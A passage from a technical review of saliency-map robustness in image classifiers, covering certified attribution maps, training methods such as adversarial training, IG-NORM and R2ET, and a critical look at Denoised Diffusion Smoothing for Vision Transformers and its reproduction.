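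The published theorem states that a pixel's label stays the same, which is slightly more than the proof shows. At the edge of the radius, the share of noisy maps that agree may have fallen from 75 to 50 per cent, so the pixel could become an abstention if the certified map were recomputed for the altered image. It could not switch from important to unimportant, because that would take a change to the image of more than twice the radius.

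A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more samples. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, almost no pixel qualified, because even a pixel that fell into the same class in all 100 copies did not provide enough evidence. A pixel whose true share is exactly 0.95 would do so about 0.6 per cent of the time, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.1 per cent.

### Which maps can be certified?

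Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs:

- five that send gradients or relevance backwards: the simple gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP
- five that combine feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM
- two that hide parts of the image and observe the score: Occlusion and RISE

The networks were ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. Each method produced one map at pixel level and another from the network's final spatial layer, enlarged to image size. For the Vision Transformer, the grid of patch tokens replaced that layer's feature maps. Anani and colleagues did not test LRP or CAM on this model, and none of the twelve methods uses attention weights as a map. The certificates therefore provide no evidence about raw attention or rollout, although the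 theory does not exclude them.

At the pixel level on ResNet-18, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for the other methods that work backwards through the network, including the simple gradient and Integrated Gradients. This fits the earlier finding that random noise alone can reshuffle their highest-scoring pixels.

Low contrast may help explain RISE's stability in other tests, but not here, because the certificate uses only the ranks of the pixels. However, RISE requires a lot of computation. Each map requires 6,000 masked versions of the image, so mapping 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 forward passes.

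Maps from the final layer were easier to certify, especially those of Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM on convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16, the methods that combine feature maps did much worse than on the convolutional networks. Anani and colleagues think this is because a Transformer's tokens lack the spatial structure of convolutional features. RISE remained stable on both types of network.

The share of certified pixels can be misleading when K is small. If a method ranked the pixels at random for every noisy copy, each pixel would be outside the top 10 per cent in about 90 per cent of the maps. With enough copies, every pixel would get the label "unimportant", and the map would count as fully certified. Anani and colleagues reduce this confusion by plotting the two labels separately.

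They also tested whether the certified pixels were in the right place. They joined four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid, computed the map for one class, and measured how many of the pixels labelled important lay in the matching photograph. Guessing would put a quarter of them there. With K at 10 per cent, LRP, RISE and Occlusion came close to a perfect score. The simple gradient and Guided Backpropagation had very high certification rates at the final layer of the convolutional networks, but placed their important pixels no better than chance. Their maps at that layer showed almost the same grid pattern for every image, which made them easy to certify.

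Conversely, at the pixel level on the larger ResNets, gradient methods had some of the best location scores, but those scores were based on the very few pixels that passed certification. Only RISE and LRP scored well on both measures.

In a final test, Anani and colleagues set the pixels labelled important to zero, starting with the most important, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class. At the pixel level, confidence dropped most steeply when they removed the pixels chosen by LRP and RISE. They interpret this as evidence of faithfulness, but the test removes more of the image when a method has more certified pixels, which makes a steep drop more likely. At the final layer, even the uninformative grid patterns caused a steep drop, probably because blanking out a regular grid across a photograph disrupts the network wherever the object is.

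### How small the certified changes are

All the guarantees with a sound proof hold only for perturbations up to a certain Euclidean length, called the radius. The next table compares several of these radii with the lengths of actual changes to a 224 × 224 colour image. The first three rows are radii, and the rest are changes.

| | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Radius used by Levine and colleagues on ImageNet | 0.03 |
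| Usual radius of Anani and colleagues | 0.10 |
| Radius for noise of 0.25 and a 90 per cent majority | 0.32 |
| One colour value changes by 8 levels out of 255 | 0.03 |
| Every value changes by 2 levels | 3.0 |
| Every value changes by 8 levels | 12.2 |
| A vertical edge between black and white moves by one pixel | 25.9 |

A common attack budget allows a change of up to 8 brightness levels to every value. The largest such change is 38 times as long as the radius of 0.32 and about 120 times as long as the radius of 0.10. Within the radius of 0.10, an attacker could change about ten of the 150,528 values by 8 levels. If the attacker spread a change as long as the radius of 0.32 equally over all the values, each would change by a fifth of a level, and ordinary image files, which store whole levels, would round the change away.

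The last row of the table is relevant to the non-additive attacks of Ajalloeian and colleagues. A certificate covers every change within its radius, including a slight enough shift or rotation. But a shift that a viewer would hardly notice can change the pixel values by far more than the radius, so the certificate offers no practical protection against it.

A certified map may still hold under a perturbation larger than the radius, but the proof does not guarantee it. The radius is small because the proof has to cover the worst possible network and the worst direction. Noise of 0.25 puts a typical noisy copy at a distance of 97 from the original image, much farther than any of the attacks move it. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any one direction, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the direction that does the most damage.

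Stronger noise would increase the radius, but reaching 12.2 with a 90 per cent majority would require a standard deviation of about 9.5. That is more than nine times the full range from black to white, and no network could recognise anything in such an image. Denoised Diffusion Smoothing, a method for Vision Transformers, removes some of the noise before the network processes each copy, which may make somewhat higher noise levels usable.

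## Can training make a model's maps more stable?

Training can make the maps of convolutional networks much harder to change, at least with the attacks that researchers have tried. Smoothing averages a finished network's maps over noisy copies of the input. A retrained network produces a steadier map without those copies, but it may be less accurate.

### Three ways to act on the gradient

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify the worst altered version of each training image instead of the original. In the form that Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, it solves

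$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the loss, which measures the classification error. PGD searches for the worst perturbation, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there.

The attack in this formula targets the prediction, and no map appears in it. It still affects the gradient. Close to $x$ the loss is nearly linear, and a linear function rises most when every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. The inner maximum is therefore roughly

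$$\ell(x, y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\rVert_1$$

The last term adds up the absolute slopes, so adversarial training penalises large slopes. Such penalties tend to push many values close to zero and leave a few large ones, which suggests the maps should become sparser.

Training makes a saliency map more stable only if curvature falls by a larger factor than the gradient does, because software rescales the map before displaying it. If training divided both by ten, an attacker could change the rescaled map as easily as before.

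Explicit penalties add a term to the loss that measures how far the map can move or how strongly the score curves. Minimising this term usually requires second derivatives. Implicit regularisation instead relies on the tendency of stochastic gradient descent with large steps to settle where curvature is low.

### When a map penalty equals adversarial training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Robust Attribution Regularization* that adversarial training is a special case of penalising changes in the map. They apply Integrated Gradients to the loss instead of the class score, and integrate from the original image $x$ to the altered image $x'$ instead of from a black image. The score $\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')$ is then pixel $i$'s share of the change in the loss. It is also the exact change in pixel $i$'s map score when a path from a black baseline to $x$ is extended to $x'$.

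Their objective for one training image is

$$\rho(x,y) = \ell(x,y) + \lambda \max_{x'}\; s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)$$

where $x'$ must stay within the budget, $s$ measures the size of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that $s$ simply adds up the scores. By completeness, the sum is $\ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective becomes

$$\rho(x,y) = \ell(x,y) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y) - \ell(x,y)\big] = \max_{x'}\, \ell(x',y)$$

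This is exactly the adversarial training objective. The result holds for any path between the two images, whether the scores are assigned to pixels or to neurons in a hidden layer. It requires $\lambda = 1$, the same label for both images, and the exact integral instead of a sum over a few points. With $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the same steps give a weighted average of the ordinary and adversarial losses.

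The plain sum is a weak measure of change because positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, an image might have two pixels, both at 0.50, and a nearby loss of $1 - 10\,|x_1 - x_2|$. Changing the pixels to (0.510, 0.509) gives them scores of −0.10 and +0.09, which add up to only −0.01, although their absolute values add up to 0.19. No nearby image has a higher loss than the original, so adversarial training at this image would not reduce these scores.

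Chen, Wu and colleagues therefore propose two stronger versions. IG-NORM penalises the sum of the absolute scores. IG-SUM-NORM adds that sum, with a weight $\beta$, to the adversarial loss:

$$\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y) + \beta\,\lVert\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\rVert_1\big]$$

For a one-layer, two-class classifier with a per-pixel perturbation budget and a loss such as the logistic loss, penalising the absolute scores with $\lambda = 1$ is provably the same as adversarial training. This is because the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no scores cancel. The two methods can differ in deeper networks.

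*FAR* (2020) generalises the idea by combining an adversarial loss with a penalty on the change in any chosen map, and includes adversarial training and IG-NORM as special cases. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) adds further penalties and points out that Integrated Gradients keeps properties such as completeness, because the training doesn't change the attribution method.

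### How much the map penalty adds

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested their methods on small networks with two convolutional layers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and on small ResNets for German traffic signs and flower photographs. They ran the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues against Integrated Gradients maps. Unlike adversarial training, this test targeted the map. They measured only images that the network classified correctly. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered images, followed by the top-k overlap after the attack, both in per cent.

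| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 / 46.6 | 90.9 / 39.0 | 98.6 / 54.2 | 86.8 / 8.1 |
| Adversarial | 98.4 / 62.6 | 85.7 / 46.1 | 97.6 / 68.9 | 83.8 / 55.9 |
| IG-NORM | 98.7 / 71.4 | 85.1 / 59.2 | 97.0 / 74.8 | 85.3 / 64.7 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3 / 72.5 | 85.4 / 72.1 | 95.7 / 74.0 | 82.4 / 66.3 |

Adversarial training alone achieved about four fifths of IG-SUM-NORM's improvement on the flower photographs, but only about a fifth on Fashion-MNIST. Training a model to resist attacks on its prediction can therefore protect its map a great deal or very little, depending on the dataset and network.

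Chen, Wu and colleagues conclude that their methods consistently protect maps better than adversarial training. This is true of top-k overlap, but IG-NORM had a lower rank correlation than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST (0.617 vs. 0.625) and on the flower dataset (0.759 vs. 0.778). The flower test set has only 136 images.

The penalty requires far more computation than ordinary training. For the traffic signs and flowers, each update used seven PGD steps with five points along the path each, then 50 points to adjust the weights. That makes 85 gradients per image instead of one, and the software has to differentiate all 85 again. Even so, training did not minimise the penalty well. On MNIST, the classification loss under IG-NORM ended at about 1, while the attribution term stayed between 10 and 20. Training was very unstable for deeper networks, and Chen, Wu and colleagues link this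 to the second derivatives.

### Protecting the ranking of the top pixels

A penalty on the total change in a map treats all pixels alike, but users look mainly at the brightest ones. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* with two altered maps of the same image. The map closer to the original in overall distance kept only 36 per cent of the top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92 per cent.

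Their training method, R2ET, protects the boundary between the top k pixels and the rest. It assumes an attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights, keeps the predicted class, and can change the image by a limited Euclidean length. The map is the gradient of the predicted class's probability. For a pixel $i$ in the top k and a pixel $j$ outside it, the gap is $h_{ij} = I_i - I_j$. A small perturbation changes the gap by about $(H_i - H_j)\cdot\delta$, where $H_i$ is the row of the Hessian for pixel $i$. To first order, the two pixels cannot change places while

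$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{h_{ij}}{\lVert H_i - H_j\rVert_2}$$

In the softplus version of the two-pixel maximum with $\beta = 10$, the map at (0.51, 0.50) is (0.525, 0.475), a gap of 0.05. The Hessian's rows are about (2.5, −2.5) and (−2.5, 2.5), and their difference has length 7.1. The formula therefore gives 0.05/7.1 ≈ 0.007, which is the distance from the point to the crease where the pixels swap ranks.

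The ratio suggests two ways to protect the ranking: widen the gap or reduce the curvature. When Chen, Guo and colleagues trained on a ratio of this kind, training hardly converged, so R2ET uses separate terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i\le k}\,\sum_{j>k} h_{ij} + \lambda_2\,\lVert H\rVert_2$$

Here the pixels are numbered from the highest score to the lowest. Setting $\lambda_1$ to zero leaves the curvature penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues used in 2020. R2ET doesn't search for an altered image during training, so it avoids most of the computation that adversarial training requires.

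The word "provable" in the paper's title refers to theoretical results rather than a certificate. One theorem shows that R2ET's objective is equivalent to training against a separate perturbation for every pair of pixels. Another gives an upper bound on how many steps an attacker's search can take before it succeeds or gets stuck, which doesn't guarantee that an attack will be slow or that it will fail. The published lower bound on the average gap uses only the Hessian at the original image, so a network that curves more strongly nearby could violate it.

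The next table shows the percentage overlap between the top 50 pixels before and after an attack designed to change their ranking. The MNIST network compares two images of digits, and the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU | 62.9 | 67.2 |
| Adversarial, one attack step | 56.0 | 61.6 |
| Curvature penalty only | 85.2 | 77.1 |
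| R2ET | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| R2ET, only pairs near the cut-off | 85.3 | 78.0 |

On images, nearly all the protection seems to come from lower curvature, since the ranking term improved on the curvature penalty by less than one percentage point. The ranking term mattered more for data in tables. On a bank's customer records, a version of R2ET that only widened the gaps kept all of the top eight features in place, compared with 78 per cent for the curvature penalty. But on criminal justice records, a softplus network did better than every version of R2ET.

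The results for adversarial training are weak evidence about that method in general. Chen, Guo and colleagues used a single-step attack to save time, and acknowledge that training with such attacks is unreliable. They used the attack to alter images in ways that changed the map, but trained the network only to classify the altered images correctly, without penalising the change in the map.

### Raising the learning rate

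In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose theory links large learning rates to low curvature, compared raising the learning rate, a remedy that takes little extra computation, with five others. They again attacked the simple gradient maps of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. For ResNet-50, they raised the learning rate a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5. Training ViT-B/16 at a single high rate was unstable, so they used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classifier. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by the average distance between the normalised maps before and after the attack.

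| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 / 0.61 | 67 / 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83 / 0.10 | 73 / 0.07 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84 / 0.11 | 74 / 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78 / 0.21 | 68 / 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 / 0.30 | 66 / 0.10 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75 / 0.10 | 63 / 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10 / 0.00 | 59 / 0.06 |

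Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. The smooth activations were softplus for ResNet-50 and GELU for the Transformer. The steadiest maps, in the last row, came from a ResNet-50 whose accuracy had fallen to chance level on ten classes, so a stability score needs an accuracy score beside it.

The large learning rate improved both accuracy and stability without extra computation, while the gradient penalty did about as well but made training roughly four times slower. The experiment was a weak test of adversarial training because it limited perturbations to 0.0001 for ResNet-50 and 0.001 for the Transformer, far less than one brightness level.

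The size of the improvement on ResNet-50 is also doubtful. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that random perturbations moved the maps of the ordinary network by 0.23 and those of the network with the large learning rate by 0.15. The attack moved the latter network's maps by only 0.10, although a search for the worst perturbation should do at least as much damage as a random one of the same size. Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack's search was poor. The attack took only ten steps and did not replace the ReLUs, so its gradient did not reflect the creases between linear pieces. The large learning rate reduced sensitivity to random perturbations by about a third, compared with five sixths for the attack.

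The improvement was also uneven on smaller images. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the simple gradient from 0.35 to 0.24 but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. Adversarial training lowered both, to 0.18 and 0.07 respectively, while the gradient penalty raised the sensitivity of the simple gradient to 0.57.

Attention-based maps responded differently. On Imagenette, the large learning rate concentrated the Transformer's attention and raised the sensitivity of rollout from 0.12 to 0.35. Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the softmax, so that the attention weights no longer had to sum to one. In this modified model, the large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and that of last-layer attention from 0.47 to 0.33, but raised that of gradient-weighted attention from 0.73 to 1.01. Even the lowered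 sensitivities of rollout and last-layer attention were higher than in the ordinary softmax model, where they were 0.12 and 0.14. The modified model also cannot use existing pre-trained weights.

### Sparser maps and lower accuracy

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a March 2026 study, tested adversarial training with budgets large enough to affect accuracy. It used the convolutional network LeNet for Fashion-MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The training attack targeted the prediction, with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1/255 for Imagenette.

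A second version added a smoothing block after the network's first block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred maps using learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. This is meant to suppress fine-grained fluctuations inside the network that would otherwise make the gradient change abruptly.

The next table compares accuracy and sparsity. The Gini index is 0 when all pixels in a map have the same score and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the importance.

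| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| Accuracy, Imagenette | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gini index, Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The Gini figures are for the simple gradient. On the two datasets of small images, adversarial training made the maps much sparser but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. On Imagenette, it lowered accuracy by 25 points, hardly changed the sparsity, and raised accuracy under attack only from 1.6 to 12.2 per cent.

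The study tested stability by adding Gaussian noise to images, rather than by attacking the maps, and compared the maps before and after for images whose prediction stayed the same. Adversarial training raised the structural similarity between the maps, and the smoothing block raised it further, especially on Imagenette.

By another measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable. Relative output stability divides the change in the map by the change in the network's output, so a lower value is better. It rose from 2.33 to 2.55 for the simple gradient on CIFAR-10, and it also rose on the other datasets. The smoothing block reversed part of the increase but never all of it.

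The study presents this as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, but the ratio can rise even when a map becomes steadier. Adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, which shrinks the denominator. If noise moved a map by 0.20 and the output by 0.10, the ratio would be 2. If training lowered these changes to 0.15 and 0.05, the ratio would rise to 3.

### More faithful, or only sparser and smoother?

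A sparser map can accurately describe a retrained network that responds to fewer pixels. To test this, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* removed pixels in order of saliency, highest first, and measured how quickly accuracy fell. A higher test score means that the map better identified the pixels the network needed. Adversarial training barely changed the simple gradient's score, which went from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.13 on Imagenette. Integrated Gradients improved from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on Imagenette.

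On the small images, sparsity therefore rose much more than faithfulness did. The modest improvements in faithfulness are also hard to interpret, because each map was tested on its own network. A network that loses more accuracy when any pixels are missing would score higher even if its map were no better.

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (March 2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues tried to improve faithfulness during training. Their method, EGAT, generates altered images with a PGD attack on the prediction and penalises differences between the Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered images. A further term pushes each map towards a guide that shows which parts of the image the network should use. Earlier methods needed people to draw these guides, but EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image.

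The greyscale guide is a questionable choice. It rewards a network for highlighting bright areas, even when they are background, such as snow behind a black cat. Small perturbations hardly change an image's brightness, so a map that copied the guide would be very stable even if it explained nothing about the prediction.

Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50 on four collections of everyday-object photographs from the VLCS benchmark and four collections of wildlife-camera photographs from Terra Incognita. The main tests attacked the prediction with a budget of 0.02, about 5 brightness levels. On the wildlife photographs, accuracy under attack was 4 to 16 per cent with ordinary training and 42 to 55 per cent with EGAT, while accuracy on unaltered images differed by at most 1.4 percentage points. In the same tests, IG-NORM lowered accuracy under attack on three of the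 four VLCS collections, so its success on small networks did not carry over.

The comparison doesn't include standard adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much of EGAT's success comes from the maps. But Chen, Chen and colleagues report that removing any of the loss terms reduced either robustness or explanation quality. They also report that training took 16 per cent longer, but this can hardly be relative to ordinary training if each altered image took ten PGD steps, since every step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

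Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted region is removed, which should be large for a faithful map. Sufficiency is the drop when only that region is kept, which should be small. Compared with ordinary training, EGAT improved comprehensiveness on seven of the eight collections but worsened sufficiency on seven. At one wildlife camera, removing the highlighted region lowered the probability by 58 percentage points instead of 43, so the region mattered more to the prediction. But keeping only that region lowered the probability by 52 points instead of 15, so the map left out more of what the prediction depended on.

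People may still prefer such maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated simple gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 when the smoothing block was also added. When they saw the three maps side by side, 58 per cent chose the one from the smoothed network as the easiest to understand. The students did not know which network had produced which map, and the networks they trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate.

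## Do the remedies proposed for Vision Transformers work?

The best-known remedy, Denoised Diffusion Smoothing (DDS), repairs some of the damage that ordinary attacks do to a Vision Transformer's saliency maps. However, neither the original study nor the attempt to reproduce it tested DDS against an attack aimed at the map itself. Most of the alternatives, including adversarial training and attribution methods designed for Transformers, have not been tested this way either.

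### What counts as a "faithful" Vision Transformer

Hu and colleagues proposed DDS in 2024 as a way to turn any Vision Transformer into a "Faithful ViT". By their definition, a model is faithful if it meets two conditions for every image $x$ and every altered image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of it:

$$V_k\big(w(x), w(x')\big) \ge \beta, \qquad D\big(\bar y(x), \bar y(x')\big) \le \gamma$$

Here $w$ is the attention map, $V_k$ is the top-k overlap, $\bar y$ is the list of class probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart two such lists are. With $k = 50$ and $\beta = 0.8$, at least 40 of the 50 highest-scoring patches must stay among the top 50.

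The second condition is needed because a stable ranking does not guarantee a stable prediction. Hu and colleagues give the example of the attention vectors (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2). Both rank the patches in the same order, but they pass very different values to the later layers, so the predicted class may change.

Despite the name, both conditions are about stability, so a model whose map and prediction never changed would meet them perfectly. Kurek and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the work in 2025, would rather call a model that meets them a robust ViT.

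### How DDS works

DDS combines randomized smoothing with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. It processes an image as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value.
2. Find the step $t$ of the diffusion model that matches this amount of noise. If a share $\alpha_t$ of the original signal's variance remains at step $t$, the match is where $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$.
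3. Scale the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and let the diffusion model clean it, working back from step $t$.
4. Run the unchanged Vision Transformer on the cleaned image and compute its map.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and combine the maps.

DDS is attractive because it does not require retraining the classifier. The random noise it adds partly masks the attacker's perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes much of the noise and the perturbation.

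By default, Hu and colleagues add noise of 8 brightness levels and clean the image in 45 steps. These settings don't match under the paper's noise schedule. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for diffusion models, step 45 corresponds to noise of about 20 levels. The diffusion model may therefore smooth away more detail than the added noise requires, which could itself help erase an attack.

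Too much noise makes the classifier less accurate. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the ViT's accuracy rose from 85.2 to 86.4 per cent with noise of 2 levels but fell to 79.6 per cent with noise of 10 levels.

### What the guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues claim that if the noise is strong enough compared with $R$, no perturbation shorter than $R$ can violate either condition. As in the proof by Liu and colleagues, the argument limits the Rényi divergence between the noisy copies of $x$ and those of $x'$, which is at most

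$$\frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $\alpha > 1$ is a parameter of the divergence (unrelated to $\alpha_t$). Cleaning the copies and running the Transformer on them cannot increase the divergence. The class probabilities therefore meet the second condition if this quantity is at most $\gamma$, which means that

$$\sigma^2 \ge \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\gamma}$$

The top-k condition gives another lower limit on $\sigma^2$, and the noise has to satisfy the stricter of the two.

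With the noise used in the experiments, the guarantee covers only tiny changes. If the model gives 90 per cent of the noisy copies one label and the rest another, the formula for the label's guarantee gives a radius of about $\sigma$, or 0.03 for noise of 8 levels. The attacks in the experiments can change every value by 8 levels, so they can be more than 350 times as long as that radius. The theorem does not cover attacks of that size, so any evidence of protection against them is experimental.

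Hu and colleagues also searched for images just outside the guaranteed radius that would change the smoothed classifier's prediction. They succeeded in 23 per cent of cases at 1.5 times the radius and in 64 per cent at twice the radius. They take this as evidence that the radius is not overly cautious. The search tested only the prediction, so it doesn't show how large a perturbation it would take to change the map.

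The guarantee also applies to the average of many maps, but the experiments did not average them. Hu and colleagues dropped the lowest 10 per cent of each map, then took each position's highest score across the maps. Suppose one patch scores 0.9 in one of ten maps and 0.1 in the others, while a second scores 0.5 in all ten. Averaging gives them 0.18 and 0.50, but taking the maximum gives 0.9 and 0.5, so a single unusual map can decide the ranking.

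### Errors in the proofs

Kurek and colleagues checked two of the theorems. They report a counterexample to the first, under which the predicted class cannot change if $\gamma$ is at or below a threshold. The theorem fails only when the divergence equals the threshold. For example, the two classes tie if their probabilities move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). Requiring $\gamma$ to be strictly below the threshold repairs the theorem.

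They could not verify the second theorem, which states how much noise DDS needs. They object that the proof relies on "utility robustness", a property the paper never defines, but this seems to be just another name for the second condition in the definition. Their objection to the top-k part is more serious. The proof needs the smallest divergence that could push too many patches out of the top k, but the published lemma takes the minimum over maps that keep enough patches in place. That minimum is zero, because an unchanged map keeps every patch in place.

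Kurek and colleagues replace this lemma with the bound from Liu and colleagues, but their corrected theorem introduces a new mistake. It requires $\sigma^2$ to be *at most* the larger of two terms, although their own derivation shows that $\sigma^2$ must exceed both. The divergence formula confirms that the condition must be a lower limit. With $\alpha = 2$ and $R = 0.1$, the divergence falls from 1 at $\sigma = 0.1$ to 0.25 at $\sigma = 0.2$, so more noise gives more protection. As printed, the condition would certify a model that added almost no noise. Kurek and colleagues also misquote the original theorem, which states the inequality correctly.

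### The original results and the reproduction

The main experiments tested whether the maps still highlighted the object after an attack. Both teams attacked ImageNet photographs that come with object outlines, then marked every pixel above the map's mean as "object". They scored the match with the true outline by intersection over union, averaged over object and background.

For Transformer Attribution on ViT, DDS raised this score from 0.62 to 0.65 in the original study and from 0.52 to 0.58 in the reproduction. The next table gives the reproduction's results for all the maps tested. Kurek and colleagues also tested Attribution Rollout, a 2022 method not in the original study.

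| Map | ViT, no attack | ViT, attack | ViT, attack with DDS | DeiT, attack | DeiT, attack with DDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| LRP | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | – | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

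On ViT, the attack lowered Transformer Attribution's score by 0.10, and DDS recovered 0.06 of that. On DeiT, DDS helped Transformer Attribution more but made raw attention worse. Kurek and colleagues suggest that DDS mainly helps methods that use gradients. This fits the DeiT results, but rollout, which uses no gradients, gained as much as Transformer Attribution on ViT.

DDS seems to do more than undo attacks. The attack hardly affected Grad-CAM on ViT, yet DDS raised the Grad-CAM score above its level for unaltered images. Combining maps from several cleaned copies of an image may produce a better outline of the object. Testing DDS on unaltered images would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to the attack.

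The reproduction is probably the better guide to the size of the effect. Kurek and colleagues noticed that the original results follow an almost perfectly regular pattern, which separate measurements rarely do. For each model, the scores for Transformer Attribution, LRP, Grad-CAM, rollout and raw attention, in that order, are spaced exactly 0.02 apart on nearly every measure. DeiT scores exactly 0.01 more than ViT, and Swin exactly 0.01 more than DeiT. Only two values in the table break the pattern.

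Other results in the original paper are much less regular. For ViT, the score with DDS fell from 0.65 under an attack of 8 levels to 0.48 at 9 levels and 0.36 at 10. Under the two stronger attacks, DDS improved on plain Transformer Attribution in three of the six comparisons across the three models and did worse in the other three. The accompanying text nevertheless states that DDS outperformed all the other methods.

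Kurek and colleagues worked from an outdated notebook that lacked most of the experiment scripts, and the original team never supplied the newer code. They also used only two noisy copies of each image. Even with two copies, processing the 4,276 photographs with Transformer Attribution took about ten hours instead of 56 minutes. Hu and colleagues describe DDS as fast, at 0.32 seconds per cleaned copy, but suggest repeating the process as many as 100,000 times, which would take about nine hours per image at that speed.

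### Why these tests don't settle the question

Both studies used PGD against the prediction and not the map, with a budget of 8/255. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report the share of images classified correctly under attacks of different sizes:

| Defence | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Noise only | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Diffusion model only | 83.0 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
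| DDS | 89.4 | 87.2 | 83.0 |

Without a defence, the attack made almost every prediction wrong. A map computed for the predicted class should then change, because it now explains a different answer. DDS restores most of the predictions, so these maps may recover just because the predicted class is right again. But the change in class can't explain everything, because rollout doesn't use the class and its score still fell from 0.60 to 0.52 in the reproduction. The attack evidently changed the attention weights too.

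Nearly all of the improvement also seems to come from the diffusion model. All the percentages in the appendix table are multiples of 1/47, so the test probably used only 47 images. If so, DDS beat the diffusion model alone by one image at 8 levels. The paper's main table contradicts these results, with an accuracy of 82 per cent for an undefended ViT under an attack of the same size.

The tests also don't measure the top-k overlap that the definition requires. They compare each map only with the object's outline, so they can miss large changes inside that outline.

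The reproduction attacked each image before applying DDS. This order favours the defence if the attacker prepares the perturbation without knowing about the noise and the diffusion model. Testing the remedy against fragility would require an attack that changes the map as much as possible while keeping the label, as X-Shift tries to do, and that takes DDS into account during the search.

### Clearer attention after adversarial training

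Adversarial training changes the Transformer itself and needs no extra computation when the model is in use. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) compares ordinary and adversarially trained versions of DeiT-S and XCiT-S. XCiT-S is a Transformer that adds convolutions and computes most of its attention between feature channels instead of patches. The attack used in training could change each pixel value by up to 4 levels.

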